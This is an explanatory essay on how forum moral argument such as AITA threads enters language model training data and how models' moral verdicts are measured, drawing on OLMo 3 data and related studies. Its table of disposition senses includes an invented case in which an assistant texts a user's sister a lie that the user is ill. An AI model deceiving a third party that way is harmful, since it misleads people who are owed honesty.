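# How informal online moral debate in pretraining data shapes the ethical dispositions of language models

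## How a language model is trained and where moral text enters

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies sell access to these models as assistants, and people ask them for help with code and for advice about families, money and neighbours. The models' answers show ethical dispositions, which are stable tendencies to judge, advise or act in one way rather than another when values conflict. For example, a given model may usually side with the person who kept a promise, even when the question is reworded.

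A language model's ethical dispositions come from training rather than line-by-line programming. The training text contains a great deal of moral argument by ordinary people on forums and social media about who behaved badly, and far less academic moral philosophy. Developers also write or select some text to shape how a model behaves. How much each of these sources contributes is an open question, and stating it properly takes some knowledge of how training works.

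### Predicting the next word

Software first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training then adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable, and repeats this process over trillions of tokens.

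The following example is an invented post in the style of r/AmITheAsshole (AITA), a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was in the wrong. A woman had promised to look after her sister's children on Saturday, but when a friend offered her a concert ticket, she told her sister she was ill. The first reply begins "You're in the", and the next word is "wrong".

Only a few words fit the grammar, such as "wrong", "right" and "clear". The usual penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that actually appears, here "wrong". A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.69, and a probability of 0.9 gives 0.11. To get from the first penalty to the second, the model's weights must capture that readers of such forums condemn a lie told to escape a promise. The prediction must also depend on the right details, since the likely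 word would be "clear" if the illness were real.

A model that correctly predicts a forum's verdict is only predicting what its members would write. If the members had cheered the lie, the same training would produce a model that predicts cheering. Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, makes the general point in *The persona selection model* that predicting a document well enough, whether a novel or a forum conversation, involves simulating the people in it.

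### The stages of training

Developers train a language model in stages, each on different text. The best-documented case is OLMo 3, a family of models with 7 or 32 billion weights from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. The paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) lists the data for every stage.

Pretraining is the first stage and by far the longest. OLMo 3 was trained on 5.93 trillion tokens from a corpus called Dolma 3, about three quarters of it web pages and most of the rest academic PDFs and code. The web pages include forum arguments, and the PDFs can include academic ethics, but the team chose neither for its moral content. To set the proportions of topics, it trained many tiny models on different mixtures and kept the mixture it expected to give the best results on mathematics, code and general knowledge. This raised the share of science and software pages and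 determined the amount of moral argument only as a side effect.

Midtraining continues next-word prediction on a smaller, more carefully selected dataset, which for OLMo 3 was 100 billion tokens, less than 2 percent of the pretraining volume. The targets were again mathematics, code and question answering. Reddit is a named source at this stage and accounts for 5.9 percent of the tokens. The team took threads from academically relevant subreddits and had GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, rewrite them as multiple-choice questions. This selection would have excluded threads about personal disputes, such as who ruined a wedding. About another 14 percent of the midtraining tokens are instructions with answers and worked reasoning, much of it written by other models. The model therefore trains on text in the voice of an assistant before post-training begins, so the stages are less distinct than their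 names suggest.

Post-training then turns the model into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model still learns to predict the next word, but in example conversations between a user and an assistant. Ettinger and colleagues report that the SFT data for OLMo 3 Instruct, the conversational version, had about 2.15 million examples. Roughly 5 percent come from three safety datasets, which cover what to refuse and how to resist attempts to trick the model. Another 14 percent are based on WildChat, a collection of real requests to chatbots, some of which presumably ask for advice about how to behave. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote many of the answers, so the data also carry the moral tone of another company's assistant. For the reasoning version, OLMo 3 Think, the developers generated chat and safety answers with the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. They then filtered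 out examples whose reasoning reflected Chinese political values, one of the clearest cases in the OLMo data of selecting text for its values.

The next stage is preference training, done here with direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one answer in each pair marked as better. It raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, using the model from before this stage as the baseline.

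OLMo 3 Instruct used about 260,000 such pairs, and a tenth of the prompts came from the safety sets. The "better" and "worse" labels mostly reflect which model wrote the answer, not human moral preferences. In many pairs, the "better" answer came from a large model, Qwen3 32B, and the "worse" one from a tiny model of the same family. GPT-4.1 ranked most of the others. If the large model handles a dilemma differently from the tiny one, that difference goes into training along with their other differences.

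The last stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the kinds of answers that scored well more likely. For mathematics and code, the grader is a program that checks the result. For open-ended chat, it is another language model, which gives a score between 0 and 1. This stage contains very little moral text. Yet when the team extended it from 750 steps to 2,300 for their 32-billion-weight Think model, the score on safety tests rose from 68.8 to 83.6, although the list of prompts contains no safety set. In the 7-billion-weight Instruct model, the same kind of training slightly lowered the safety score, from 89.9 to 87.6. Safety tests are a narrow measure of conduct, but these results show that the amount of moral text in a stage does not reliably predict the stage's effect.

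The OLMo 3 data include no written statement of values, but some other developers have one. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on an open model family from Switzerland, describes a published charter of principles meant to guide the models' behaviour, and Anthropic has a constitution for Claude. Besides using such a text in post-training, a developer can mix it into the earlier stages, or have a model write thousands of synthetic documents based on it and mix those in.

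### Base model and assistant

Before post-training, the model is called the base model. If given the babysitting story, it will continue the document, perhaps with an edit by the poster or with replies from strangers who disagree, since that is what tends to follow such a post. After post-training, the assistant answers as a single speaker in a fairly steady voice.

Anthropic points out that a base model can already serve as a rudimentary assistant if the text is laid out as a dialogue between a user and an assistant. Anthropic's theory is that post-training refines a persona the base model could already simulate, though it is unsure how complete this theory is. The company also notes that post-training grew substantially in scale during 2025. The theory may describe heavily post-trained models less well than lightly post-trained ones.

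Comparing a base model with its assistant shows the overall effect of post-training, but attributing that effect to one stage is harder. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) explains that a single training sequence can't separate a stage's own effect from what it inherited, because each stage starts from the model the previous one produced. The study therefore compares five sequences, which all begin with SFT but differ in whether DPO, reinforcement learning or both follow, and in what order. Existing versions of OLMo 3 allow a similar comparison. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) uses 13 saved versions of the 7-billion-weight model, six of which went from the base model to reinforcement learning without SFT or DPO.

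### Why the evidence comes from open models

Researchers need a model's training text to trace its moral answers back to their sources. The leading commercial developers keep this text secret, and they have become more secretive. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual assessment of large developers, found that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and that training data is among the subjects on which companies disclose least.

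Tracing a model's behaviour to individual documents requires the pretraining corpus as well as the weights, as Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) stress in *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?*. Their method also needs checkpoints, the copies of a model saved at different points in training. Many companies publish weights, which let anyone run a model and test its judgements, but few projects release both the corpus and the checkpoints. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), an audit of 41 model releases, classes OLMo, Apertus and Marin as fully reproducible, and *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a newer family released with checkpoints from every major stage. *Represented but misread* (2026) used releases of this kind to follow OLMo and Apertus models through post-training one stage at a time.

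This skews the evidence in two ways. First, most of the open models are small (the largest OLMo 3 has 32 billion weights), so for now any conclusion about the leading commercial assistants involves extrapolation. That may change, since *Project Greenhouse* (2026) mentions an open training run of 535 billion weights under way in October 2026. Second, the open models share much of their data. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, found that OLMo 3 and the smaller Marin model have seven datasets in common, so a result that appears in both is closer to one observation than to two. For their own study, they chose OLMo 3, Falcon2 and Pythia, whose training data do not overlap.

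### What "how much" can mean

The question about moral text involves two separate comparisons, one between informal moral debate and curated moral text, and the other between pretraining and post-training. Informal moral debate is the arguing that non-specialists do online. Curated moral text is anything selected or produced for its quality or effect, including academic philosophy and a developer's constitution. Either kind of text can be used at either stage. A philosophy paper in Dolma 3 is curated text in pretraining, and a developer who fine-tunes a model on AITA threads is using forum text in post-training. Evidence that post-training is powerful therefore does not by itself show that forum text has little effect.

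"How much" is itself ambiguous. It can mean the effect per document: how far one more text of a given kind would move the model. Or it can mean the total effect of all the texts of that kind, which also depends on how many there are and on whether they pull in the same direction. With invented numbers, let one unit be a tiny shift towards condemning white lies:

| Text | Documents | Shift per document | Total shift |
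|---|---|---|---|
| Forum threads that all condemn | 2,000,000 | +1 | +2,000,000 |
| Forum threads, 60% condemning and 40% excusing | 2,000,000 | +1 or −1 | +400,000 |
| Curated documents that all condemn | 5,000 | +100 | +500,000 |

In every row, a curated document has a hundred times the effect of a forum thread. A unanimous forum still has four times the total effect of the curated set, but if the forum is divided, its threads mostly cancel and the curated set has the larger total. A developer who generates 45,000 more curated documents would raise the curated set's total to 5,000,000, which is more than even the unanimous forum's.

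The table simplifies by adding the shifts up. In real training, repeated or similar documents bring diminishing returns, and the effect of a text depends on what the model has already learned. The OLMo 3 mathematics scores show how much the effect per token can differ between training stages, and why that difference is hard to interpret. After 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, the 7-billion-weight model scored 23.5 on a group of mathematics tests. After 100 billion tokens of midtraining, it scored 59.8. Midtraining raised the score roughly ninety times as much per token, but it started with a model that had already been pretrained, and nobody would expect those 100 billion tokens to give the same result on their own. Mathematics scores also can't show whether carefully chosen moral text has a comparable advantage.

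Pretraining data far exceeds fine-tuning data in volume. Ceron and colleagues classified about 6 percent of sampled Dolma 3 documents as leaning politically left or right, compared with 2.6 percent of the SFT examples for OLMo 3 Instruct. The first dataset is 4.05 terabytes and the second is 3 gigabytes. Multiplying share by size gives pretraining about three thousand times as much political text, although this estimate is crude because the shares count documents, not bytes. The ratio for everyday moral argument could well differ, but it is very unlikely to differ enough to close the gap.

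Research methods differ in whether they estimate a text's effect per document or its total effect. Matlin and colleagues sampled up to 10,000 documents from each of 576 categories of web text and averaged an estimate of influence within each category. Their scores reflect the effect per document, so a rare kind of page counts as much as a common one. Data ablation, in which researchers train otherwise identical models with and without some kind of text, comes closer to the total effect of the amount they add or remove. Ettinger and colleagues ran such a test on the rewritten Reddit threads. Replacing half of 10 billion tokens of web pages with the threads raised the score on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, from 55.6 to 58.8 but lowered the score on grade-school mathematics from 22.4 to 21.2.

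## What informal moral debate is and how much of it models read

Informal moral debate is argument on forums and social media about whether something a person did, or is about to do, is right. The participants aren't speaking as experts or for an institution, and they usually give reasons for their judgements. The setting matters because strangers can answer back and no editor decides what appears. One example is a reply telling a babysitter that she was in the wrong.

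Models also read moral content in many other kinds of text. Evidence that novels or sermons shape a model's ethics would not be evidence that forums do, so informal moral debate must be defined before it is counted. The examples in this table are invented.

| Outside the definition | Nearby text that counts |
|---|---|
| Journalism: a report that a mayor hid a donation | Readers' comments on whether the mayor did wrong |
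| Fiction: a novel about a daughter who abandons her father | A book-club thread on whether she was right to leave |
| Religious teaching: a sermon on honesty | A church forum thread on whether a member should have lied to his mother |
| Political campaigning: a leaflet calling for rent control | A thread on whether a landlord was wrong to evict a tenant at Christmas |
| Talk about AI: a thread predicting that AI will turn on people | A thread on whether a student was wrong to let a chatbot write a eulogy |
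| Academic philosophy: a journal article on promising | A thread in which one poster quotes Kant at another over a broken promise |

Political argument is the hardest of these to separate from informal moral debate, because people on forums often argue about politicians. As a working rule, the definition includes arguments about what a particular person did, even if that person is a senator, but excludes arguments about policy. Talk about AI also needs separating, because it may affect a model by describing systems like the model itself rather than by showing how people judge each other.

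Some cases are hard to classify. A philosopher's blog posts are specialist writing even when the tone is chatty, so they don't count as informal moral debate. Lay readers' comments on those posts do count, provided they argue about conduct and not about whether Kant is consistent. If the philosopher replies under her own name, that is still expert writing, but her pseudonymous comment on AITA counts because nothing in the text identifies her as a philosopher.

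In an advice column, only the comments below the column count as informal moral debate. The reader's letter looks just like an AITA post, but a paid writer answers it and an editor publishes it, so the column itself is journalism. A book-club thread about what a fictional daughter did also counts, because members judge her actions as they would judge a neighbour's. A thread about whether the novel's ending was rushed does not count.

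### The AITA forum

AITA is about as close to pure informal moral debate as a large forum gets. Posters tell their own side of a conflict, and readers answer with a verdict code and an explanation. Here are the five codes, with the sort of reason a reader might give in the babysitting case:

| Code | Meaning | Possible reason |
|---|---|---|
| YTA | The poster behaved badly | She lied to get out of a promise |
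| NTA | The poster behaved acceptably | Her sister treats her as free childcare |
| ESH | Everyone behaved badly | She lied, and her sister never asks politely |
| NAH | Nobody behaved badly | Plans change, and the sister found someone else |
| INFO | The post leaves out something important | How often does she babysit? |

Readers also vote comments up or down, and the code in the top-voted comment becomes the verdict on the post, even if most points went to comments with a different code. For example, if the top comment excuses the babysitter and has 900 points, while the next three condemn her and have 800 each, the verdict is NTA, although the comments condemning her have 2,400 points in total. Users who write top-voted comments receive a flair, a badge that shows how many they have written.

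*Morality in The Mundane*, a study of the reasoning in AITA comments, collected 351,067 posts and 10.3 million direct replies posted between June 2013, when the forum began, and November 2021. It left out deleted material and posts with fewer than ten direct replies. In a subset of 120,760 comments that gave either NTA or YTA, about 60% said NTA. This subset is unusual, because every comment in it had a score above 100 and came from a user with a flair, and every post came from someone who had mentioned their gender. The study also dropped the verdicts that blame everyone or nobody, so the split doesn't show how common those are. Anyone who scores a model against AITA verdicts has to allow for the skew towards NTA, since a model that always gave that answer would score fairly well.

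The posters are also an unusual group. About 90 percent of those in the subset were women, judging by tags such as "25f" and words such as "mother". A hand check of 300 posts agreed with this method 94 percent of the time. Earlier work by De Candia and colleagues, which the study cites, found that readers were more likely to condemn young and male posters. Readers nearly always hear only one side of the quarrel.

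Research on social media commonly finds that a small share of accounts writes most of the posts, so a vocal minority can pass for the public. The AITA data give a rough idea of the scale. Excluding deleted accounts, 46,519 commenters wrote 104,915 of the high-scoring comments in the study, or a little over two each. That average doesn't suggest that a tiny group wrote most of them, although some commenters may have written far more than two. But Reddit had more than 52 million daily users in 2021, according to a company figure cited in *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* (Trager, Ziabari and colleagues, 2022). These commenters, whose comments span several years, would make up less than 0.1% of a single day's users.

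None of this evidence measures how far AITA's verdicts depart from what most people think, which would require putting the same conflicts to a random sample of the public. People who only read and vote leave no text, so a model learns nothing from them directly. Next-word prediction also gives every token the same weight, so a long comment with a score of two can contribute more to training than a short one with a score of two thousand, unless the developer filters comments by score.

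Most of Reddit has far less moral debate than AITA. To study moral language, Trager and colleagues collected 16,123 comments from 12 subreddits that they expected to be full of it, including AITA, r/relationship_advice, r/confession and r/politics. Even there, comments with moral sentiment were too rare for random sampling alone to yield enough, so the team scored each comment by its similarity to a list of moral words and drew half of its sample from the top 5 percent.

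At least three trained annotators labelled each comment. They looked for care, equality, proportionality (people getting what they deserve), loyalty, authority and purity, which are six concerns from moral foundations theory, a psychological account of what people moralise about. A seventh label, thin morality, covers comments that approve or condemn without appealing to any of the six, such as "that was wrong". An eighth records whether the moral sentiment is explicit or implicit. The annotators were students, more liberal and from richer families than the average American, which matters because the task is subjective. Because of the deliberate oversampling, the collection can't be used to estimate what fraction of ordinary Reddit comments are moral. But it shows that a corpus's share of Reddit text would greatly overstate its share of moral debate.

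### How forum text gets into a corpus

Forum debate enters training data most directly through a dump, a copy of a whole forum that a developer takes from an archive or through the site's API (the interface that lets programs request posts). Wettig, Lo and colleagues recount in *Organize the Web* (2025) that developers of early corpora combined hand-picked sources such as Wikipedia and Reddit, but that web crawling took over when models began to need trillions of tokens. Of the seven open models whose sources Ceron and colleagues tabulate (OLMo 2, Marin, SmolLM3, Apertus, Falcon2, Pythia and EuroLLM), only Falcon2 has Reddit as a separate source.

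The other six may still include forum text, because the table covers only named datasets. A general web crawl picks up whatever forum pages it can reach, along with the comments under news articles and blogs. Crawls are probably the main way this text gets into most current open models, and they are the hardest to measure because nobody labels the pages as they are collected.

Reddit has also been used to select other people's writing for training data. For GPT-2 in 2019, OpenAI collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The corpus contained those pages but left out the Reddit discussions of them, including any moral debate.

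Licences are a newer way for developers to get posts. Mike Masnick of the news site Techdirt mentions that Reddit has an API deal with Google. A deal like this shows that a developer can get the posts, but not how many it trains on or whether they include posts from AITA.

Reddit is also suing companies, including Anthropic, that it accuses of taking posts without permission. In *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*, Rijo (2026) reports that in September 2026 Judge Trina Thompson found Anthropic bound by Reddit's user agreement, citing 100,000 alleged visits by bots. The ruling was about which court should hear the five claims and did not decide whether Anthropic broke the agreement.

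In a second suit, filed in October 2025, Reddit alleges that the AI search company Perplexity and several data scrapers, including SerpApi, took its posts from Google's search results. Masnick's *Reddit's 'AI Scraping' Lawsuit Is An Attack On The Open Internet* (Techdirt, 2025) objects that users, not Reddit, hold the copyright in the posts, and that SerpApi was scraping Google. A federal judge in Manhattan largely declined to dismiss the case, according to Law360's *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal*. MediaPost's *Reddit Can Proceed With Scraping Claims Against Perplexity, SerpApi* (2026) reported the ruling on August 3.

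The Perplexity case is relevant to a model's dispositions only if the posts were used to train the model. An AI search engine can also fetch a thread to answer a single question, which doesn't change the model's weights.

### What cleaning does to forum text

Developers discard most of what they crawl. For Dolma 3, Ettinger and colleagues first removed spam, non-English pages and pages that mostly repeat themselves. They then deleted exact copies, near-copies and long repeated passages, which cut 38.7 billion web documents to 9.7 billion. From each cluster of near-copies, they kept the one with the latest crawl date, which for a growing thread would often be the version with the most replies. If dozens of sites have copied a popular AITA post, deduplication should reduce the copies to one or a few. But it would not remove a thousand differently worded threads that condemn the same kind of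 lie, so a widespread opinion keeps much of its weight in the data.

Next, the team gave each page a quality score using a classifier, a small program trained to tell good examples from ordinary web text. The good examples included chatbot conversations and ELI5, a set of questions and answers from the subreddit Explain Like I'm Five. The standard of quality is therefore partly based on Reddit writing, though writing that explains things rather than judges people.

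The team ranked pages only against others on the same topic, so a page about a family quarrel was compared with other pages about social life. High-ranking pages then went into the training mix several times. In one example from the paper, the bottom 40 percent of pages are dropped and the top 5 percent appear seven times each. Matlin and colleagues counted about 3.87 billion documents in the finished mix but only 1.26 billion distinct ones, so the average document appears about three times. If the classifier scores forum threads as its training examples suggest, a thread that resembles a clear explanation could have several times the weight of an angrier one on the same subject.

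### The size of the shares

The best available measurements use WebOrganizer, a scheme that assigns each web page one of 24 topics and one of 24 formats. Wettig and colleagues had a large model, Llama 3.1 405B, label a sample of pages, then trained small classifiers to label pages in the same way across a 200-billion-token corpus from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

No category is about morality. The format Comment Section covers discussion forums such as Reddit, while Q&A Forum covers sites such as Quora and Stack Exchange. The topic Social Life includes family, friends, relationships and community, so most AITA threads would presumably be classified as Social Life and Comment Section. Philosophy falls under the topic Literature, along with literary criticism and linguistics, and the format of a philosophy paper would be Academic Writing.

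Wettig and colleagues also measured how two popular quality filters change the mixture. FineWeb-Edu favours pages that a model rates as educational. DCLM-fasttext favours pages that resemble a reference set made up mostly of GPT-4 conversations. The figures are percentages of the corpus:

| Category | Before filtering | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM-fasttext |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment Section (format) | 8.3 | 4.4 | 12.4 |
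| Q&A Forum (format) | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| Social Life (topic) | 4.8 | 1.3 | 4.4 |
| Academic Writing (format) | 2.7 | 9.7 | 4.9 |
| Literature (topic, includes philosophy) | 4.9 | 5.9 | 7.7 |

These shares are approximate. On pages where the large model was confident, the small classifiers matched its labels more than 90 percent of the time overall, but only about 80 percent for the format with the lowest agreement. The shares for small categories such as Q&A Forum could be noticeably inaccurate.

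Combining a topic with a format gives a closer match to the two kinds of text that matter here. Wettig and colleagues found that topic and format are nearly independent across the corpus, so multiplying their shares gives a rough estimate for each combination. Before filtering, forum pages about social life, counting both forum formats, make up about 0.44 percent of the corpus (4.8 percent of 9.1 percent). Academic writing in the humanities makes up about 0.13 percent (4.9 percent of 2.7 percent), so the forum share is roughly three times as large.

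After filtering with DCLM-fasttext, the same calculation gives 0.66 percent for forum pages and 0.38 percent for humanities papers, so the forums still lead, but by less. After FineWeb-Edu, it gives 0.07 percent for forum pages and 0.57 percent for humanities papers, a ratio of about eight to one in favor of the papers. If these estimates are roughly right, we can't assume that every model was trained on far more forum debate about relationships than humanities scholarship. For web text, the balance can depend on which filter the developer picked.

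The exact numbers are unreliable. Independence holds only on average, and people probably discuss relationships on forums more often than the multiplication implies. In many relationship threads, people ask for practical help and nobody is judged. Many moral arguments also take place in threads about renting or work, which fall under other topics. Academic ethics is only one part of philosophy, which is only one of the subjects under Literature. The ratio of everyday moral debate to academic ethics could therefore be much larger than the ratio of the two broad categories.

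The choice of benchmark can matter as much as the filter. Wettig and colleagues also predicted which mixture of topics would give the best score on particular tests. For MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, the predicted mixture cut Social Life from 4.8 percent to 0.1 percent. For HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it raised Social Life to 6.1 percent. Aiming for a high MMLU score could therefore remove nearly all of this text, again as a side effect.

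Matlin and colleagues used WebOrganizer to classify the web pages and academic PDFs in Dolma 3, a current corpus, by topic and format, counting each document once. This gives direct counts for at least the largest combinations of topic and format. Scientific papers are by far the largest, at 14.4 percent of tokens. Fiction and other creative writing under Literature make up 2.2 percent, or 47 billion tokens. The only forum category in the top twenty is comment sections about games, at 0.76 percent.

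Neither humanities papers nor any kind of Social Life page makes the top twenty, so each of those combinations holds at most 0.75 percent, or about 16 billion tokens. This upper limit doesn't show which of the two is larger. But Dolma 3 has at least 2.9 times as much creative writing as AITA-style comment sections, which is one more reason to treat fiction and forum debate separately. These are shares of distinct documents, and the shares OLMo 3 was trained on depend on how often each page was repeated.

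AITA alone must be a very small source of pretraining data. If each of the 10.3 million replies in *Morality in The Mundane* were 200 tokens long, the upper limit for the paper's subset, they would total about 2 billion tokens, or around 0.03 percent of the 5.93 trillion in OLMo 3's pretraining. This estimate leaves out posts, replies to replies and everything since 2021, but it also assumes that a crawl caught every thread. If informal moral debate has a large total effect on models, most of that effect must come from the many other places where people argue about conduct.

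The Pile, the 2020 corpus used to train Pythia, included PhilPapers, an archive of philosophy papers, as one of its smaller components. Dolma 3 has no separate philosophy component, so any philosophy it contains is mixed in with its other PDFs and web pages. The exact share of philosophy in Dolma 3 is unknown, as are the share that comes from Reddit's own pages and the share of any large corpus that is AITA-style moral argument. For the leading commercial models, even the sizes of the broad categories are unknown.

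## Ethical dispositions and how they are measured

Researchers need to decide what to measure before they can find out how forum argument affects a model. A model's "values" may mean any of four things: its knowledge of what people condemn, the verdicts it gives, the values it expresses in advice, or how it acts when doing the right thing requires a sacrifice.

The babysitting story shows how these can come apart. The woman with the concert ticket now has an AI assistant that can send messages for her. Its behaviour here is invented:

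| Sense | What the assistant does | Usual measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing what people condemn | It predicts that most forum readers would condemn a lie about being ill | Multiple-choice moral tests |
| Giving a verdict | Asked who is in the wrong, it answers that she is | Agreement with forum verdicts |
| Expressing values in advice | Asked how to handle Saturday, it tells her she deserves a night off | Values found in open answers |
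| Acting under pressure | Told to get her out of babysitting without a row, it texts her sister that she is ill | Choices in scenarios where the model plays a role |

An assistant could easily do all of this, since a model can predict what people condemn and still do it. The first row requires only an accurate prediction about other people, which next-word training rewards. The last row depends on what the model does when a user's wishes conflict with a norm, and post-training gives it plenty of practice at doing what users ask.

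A language model can know what people condemn without having an ethical disposition. Its verdicts, advice and actions show such a disposition only if they stay much the same when the prompt is reworded.

### Multiple-choice tests

*Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) uses two typical tests, MoralChoice and Norm Bank. MoralChoice has 1,367 short scenarios, each with two possible actions. In about half, one action is clearly better, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run. In the rest, both actions break some moral rule. The researchers record the probability the model gives to "A" and to "B", then swap the options and average the results, because models can favour an option for its position. In Norm Bank, the model judges everyday acts by choosing "It's good", "It's acceptable" or "It's wrong".

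A model that chooses to help the victim may be predicting what people approve of or giving its own verdict, and the letter it picks doesn't show which. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, also object that such tests identify the morally relevant features in advance and reward predicting the verdict rather than reasoning towards it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related difficulty, which Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem. It is hard to tell whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data.

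Shaw and colleagues list ETHICS, a well-known set of moral questions, among the tests that take scenarios from AITA. A good score on ETHICS may therefore partly reflect agreement with Reddit users, which complicates using it to study forum influence.

In their own experiment, Shaw and colleagues put a short, irrelevant passage, such as one about a foul smell, before each question. On the clear-cut MoralChoice scenarios, unpleasant passages lowered the probability that Llama 3.2 3B would follow the moral rule by more than 30 percent on average. This was the worst case, and Llama was an outlier because even pleasant passages made its answers worse. GPT-4.1, the only large commercial model of the four, showed no significant shift when it judged Norm Bank acts or AITA posts. Much of the evidence on open models comes from small ones, so their answers to a single wording of a question deserve some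 suspicion.

### Agreement with forum verdicts

AITA gives researchers long, realistic cases with a human verdict attached. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas*, gave 10,826 posts to seven models, along with the forum's definitions of its five verdicts. They compared the models' answers with the verdict in each post's top comment. The models are now several generations old. These are the percentages of posts that received the two commonest verdicts:

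| Judge | NTA (poster not at fault) | YTA (poster at fault) |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 76.4 | 17 |
| GPT-4 | 75 | 12.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 55.3 | 31.3 |
| Claude Haiku | 86.9 | 8.3 |
| PaLM 2 Bison | 88.1 | 7.3 |
| Gemma 7B | 60.8 | 14.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 7.6 | 6.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1 | 79.2 |

A model and the forum can condemn similar numbers of posts without condemning the same ones, so the study measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. GPT-4 came closest to Reddit, with an alpha of 0.34. Calculating from the published shares, that means it matched the forum's verdict on roughly 73 percent of posts. A model that always answered NTA would have matched 76 percent, but its alpha would be about zero because it would never identify a post the forum condemned. The percentage of matches is therefore very misleading here,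 since it would rank that model above GPT-4, which could distinguish the two kinds of post to some extent.

In one post in the study, the poster's anxious sister had asked them to buy her an emergency contraceptive pill, which the shop kept locked away. The poster told her to do it herself. The top commenter condemned the poster because the stakes were too high for a lesson in confidence. The seven models gave four different verdicts, and most of their answers weighed the sister's need for support against her need to grow, without considering what the pill was for.

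Each model's verdicts were much more consistent across repeated runs than with other models' verdicts. GPT-4 had an alpha of 0.85 across its runs, and Claude Haiku had 0.89. As a group, the models' verdicts did follow the forum's opinion. The more models chose NTA or YTA for a post, the larger the share of commenters who had chosen the same verdict.

A post's top comment doesn't show how divided readers were, so *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) compared models with the full distribution of readers' judgements. Because models had been trained on so much of the forum, the team had GPT-4o mini rewrite 22,451 posts from the second half of 2024 without AITA's language and structure. They then asked the same model three times whether each new version looked like an AITA post, and kept only the 7.2 percent that it never identified as one. This left 1,618 dilemmas with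 51,776 human judgements, or about 32 each. Because this filter selected the stories that least resembled AITA posts, the results may not hold for typical ones.

The team asked each model about a dilemma as many times as people had judged it, then compared the share of people who found the conduct acceptable with the share of the model's answers that did. If 60 percent of people excused the babysitter and the model excused her 90 percent of the time, the gap would be 30 points. The average gap was 25 points for the GPT models, 28 for the Claude models and 22 for a "council" that pooled answers from different models. The models matched people well when at least 90 percent of people agreed. Where people were almost evenly split, the gap rose to about 30 points for the council and 34 for the GPT models.

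Part of that rise comes from the measure itself. If 16 of 32 readers excuse the poster, a model that gives the same answer 32 times will be 50 points off, whichever answer it gives. A single reader who gave the same answer 32 times would be just as far off. The gap shows that the model poorly represents the range of opinions on the forum, which matters to someone seeking that range, but it doesn't show that few people there would share the model's verdict.

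Russo and colleagues also sorted the values mentioned in the explanations into 60 kinds. Nine of the ten most common were the same for models and people, with autonomy first on both lists. But the top ten made up 81.6 percent of the models' mentions and only 35.2 percent of the people's. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3 percent of the models' mentions and 5.5 percent of the people's. A few models can be expected to mention a narrower range of values than thousands of commenters, but a model that reproduced the forum's reasons in proportion would not mention autonomy four times as often.

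Models told to answer as AITA members of a particular age and gender did slightly worse than the GPT models with no such instruction. Giving the models sets of values drawn from human explanations on similar topics reduced the gap from 22 points to 8, and from 24 to 11 on 300 new posts. The models could evidently produce much of the human range of verdicts when told which values to weigh, so their usual verdicts reflect only part of what they can do.

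### How far a change of wording moves the verdict

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) reports the most thorough test of stability. Gemini 2.5 Flash edited 2,939 AITA posts from January to March 2025 in eleven ways without changing the central conflict. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B then judged the originals and the edited versions.

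Trivial edits, such as adding a remark about the weather, changed 7.5 percent of verdicts. The models changed their verdicts about as often when they judged the same text again (4 to 13 percent, depending on the model), so these edits had little effect of their own. Changes in point of view altered 24.3 percent of verdicts. Retelling the story in the third person had the largest effect, at 27.3 percent. Keeping the story in the first person but removing its AITA language, with "Am I at fault" replacing "AITA", still changed 21.3 percent. The models' verdicts therefore seem to depend partly on recognising the forum's format. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva concede that a retelling can subtly alter things that matter morally, such as how deliberate an act seems, so not every changed verdict is a mistake.

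Adding remarks meant to persuade changed 10.8 percent of the models' verdicts, sometimes in an unexpected direction. One poster had questioned his girlfriend's choice to drink caffeinated tea, which tended to make her anxious. Three of the four models initially blamed nobody. When the edited post ended with him insisting he had done nothing wrong, three models blamed him.

The instability is concentrated in the less clear-cut cases. Across all the edits, verdicts that blamed the other party changed only 8.9 percent of the time, while those that blamed nobody changed 54 percent. A model may have a real disposition to excuse someone whose flatmate stole from them, but only a weak leaning in the case of the caffeinated tea.

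A model's verdict also depends on how researchers ask for it. Using a sample of 1,200 original and edited posts, van Nuenen and Sachdeva tried asking for the verdict before the explanation, asking for the explanation first, and moving the instructions to the system prompt, a separate message that sets up the conversation. On average, any two of these arrangements produced the same verdict only 67.6 percent of the time, although none of them added any facts. Even models that write out long reasoning before answering changed 19.4 percent of their verdicts.

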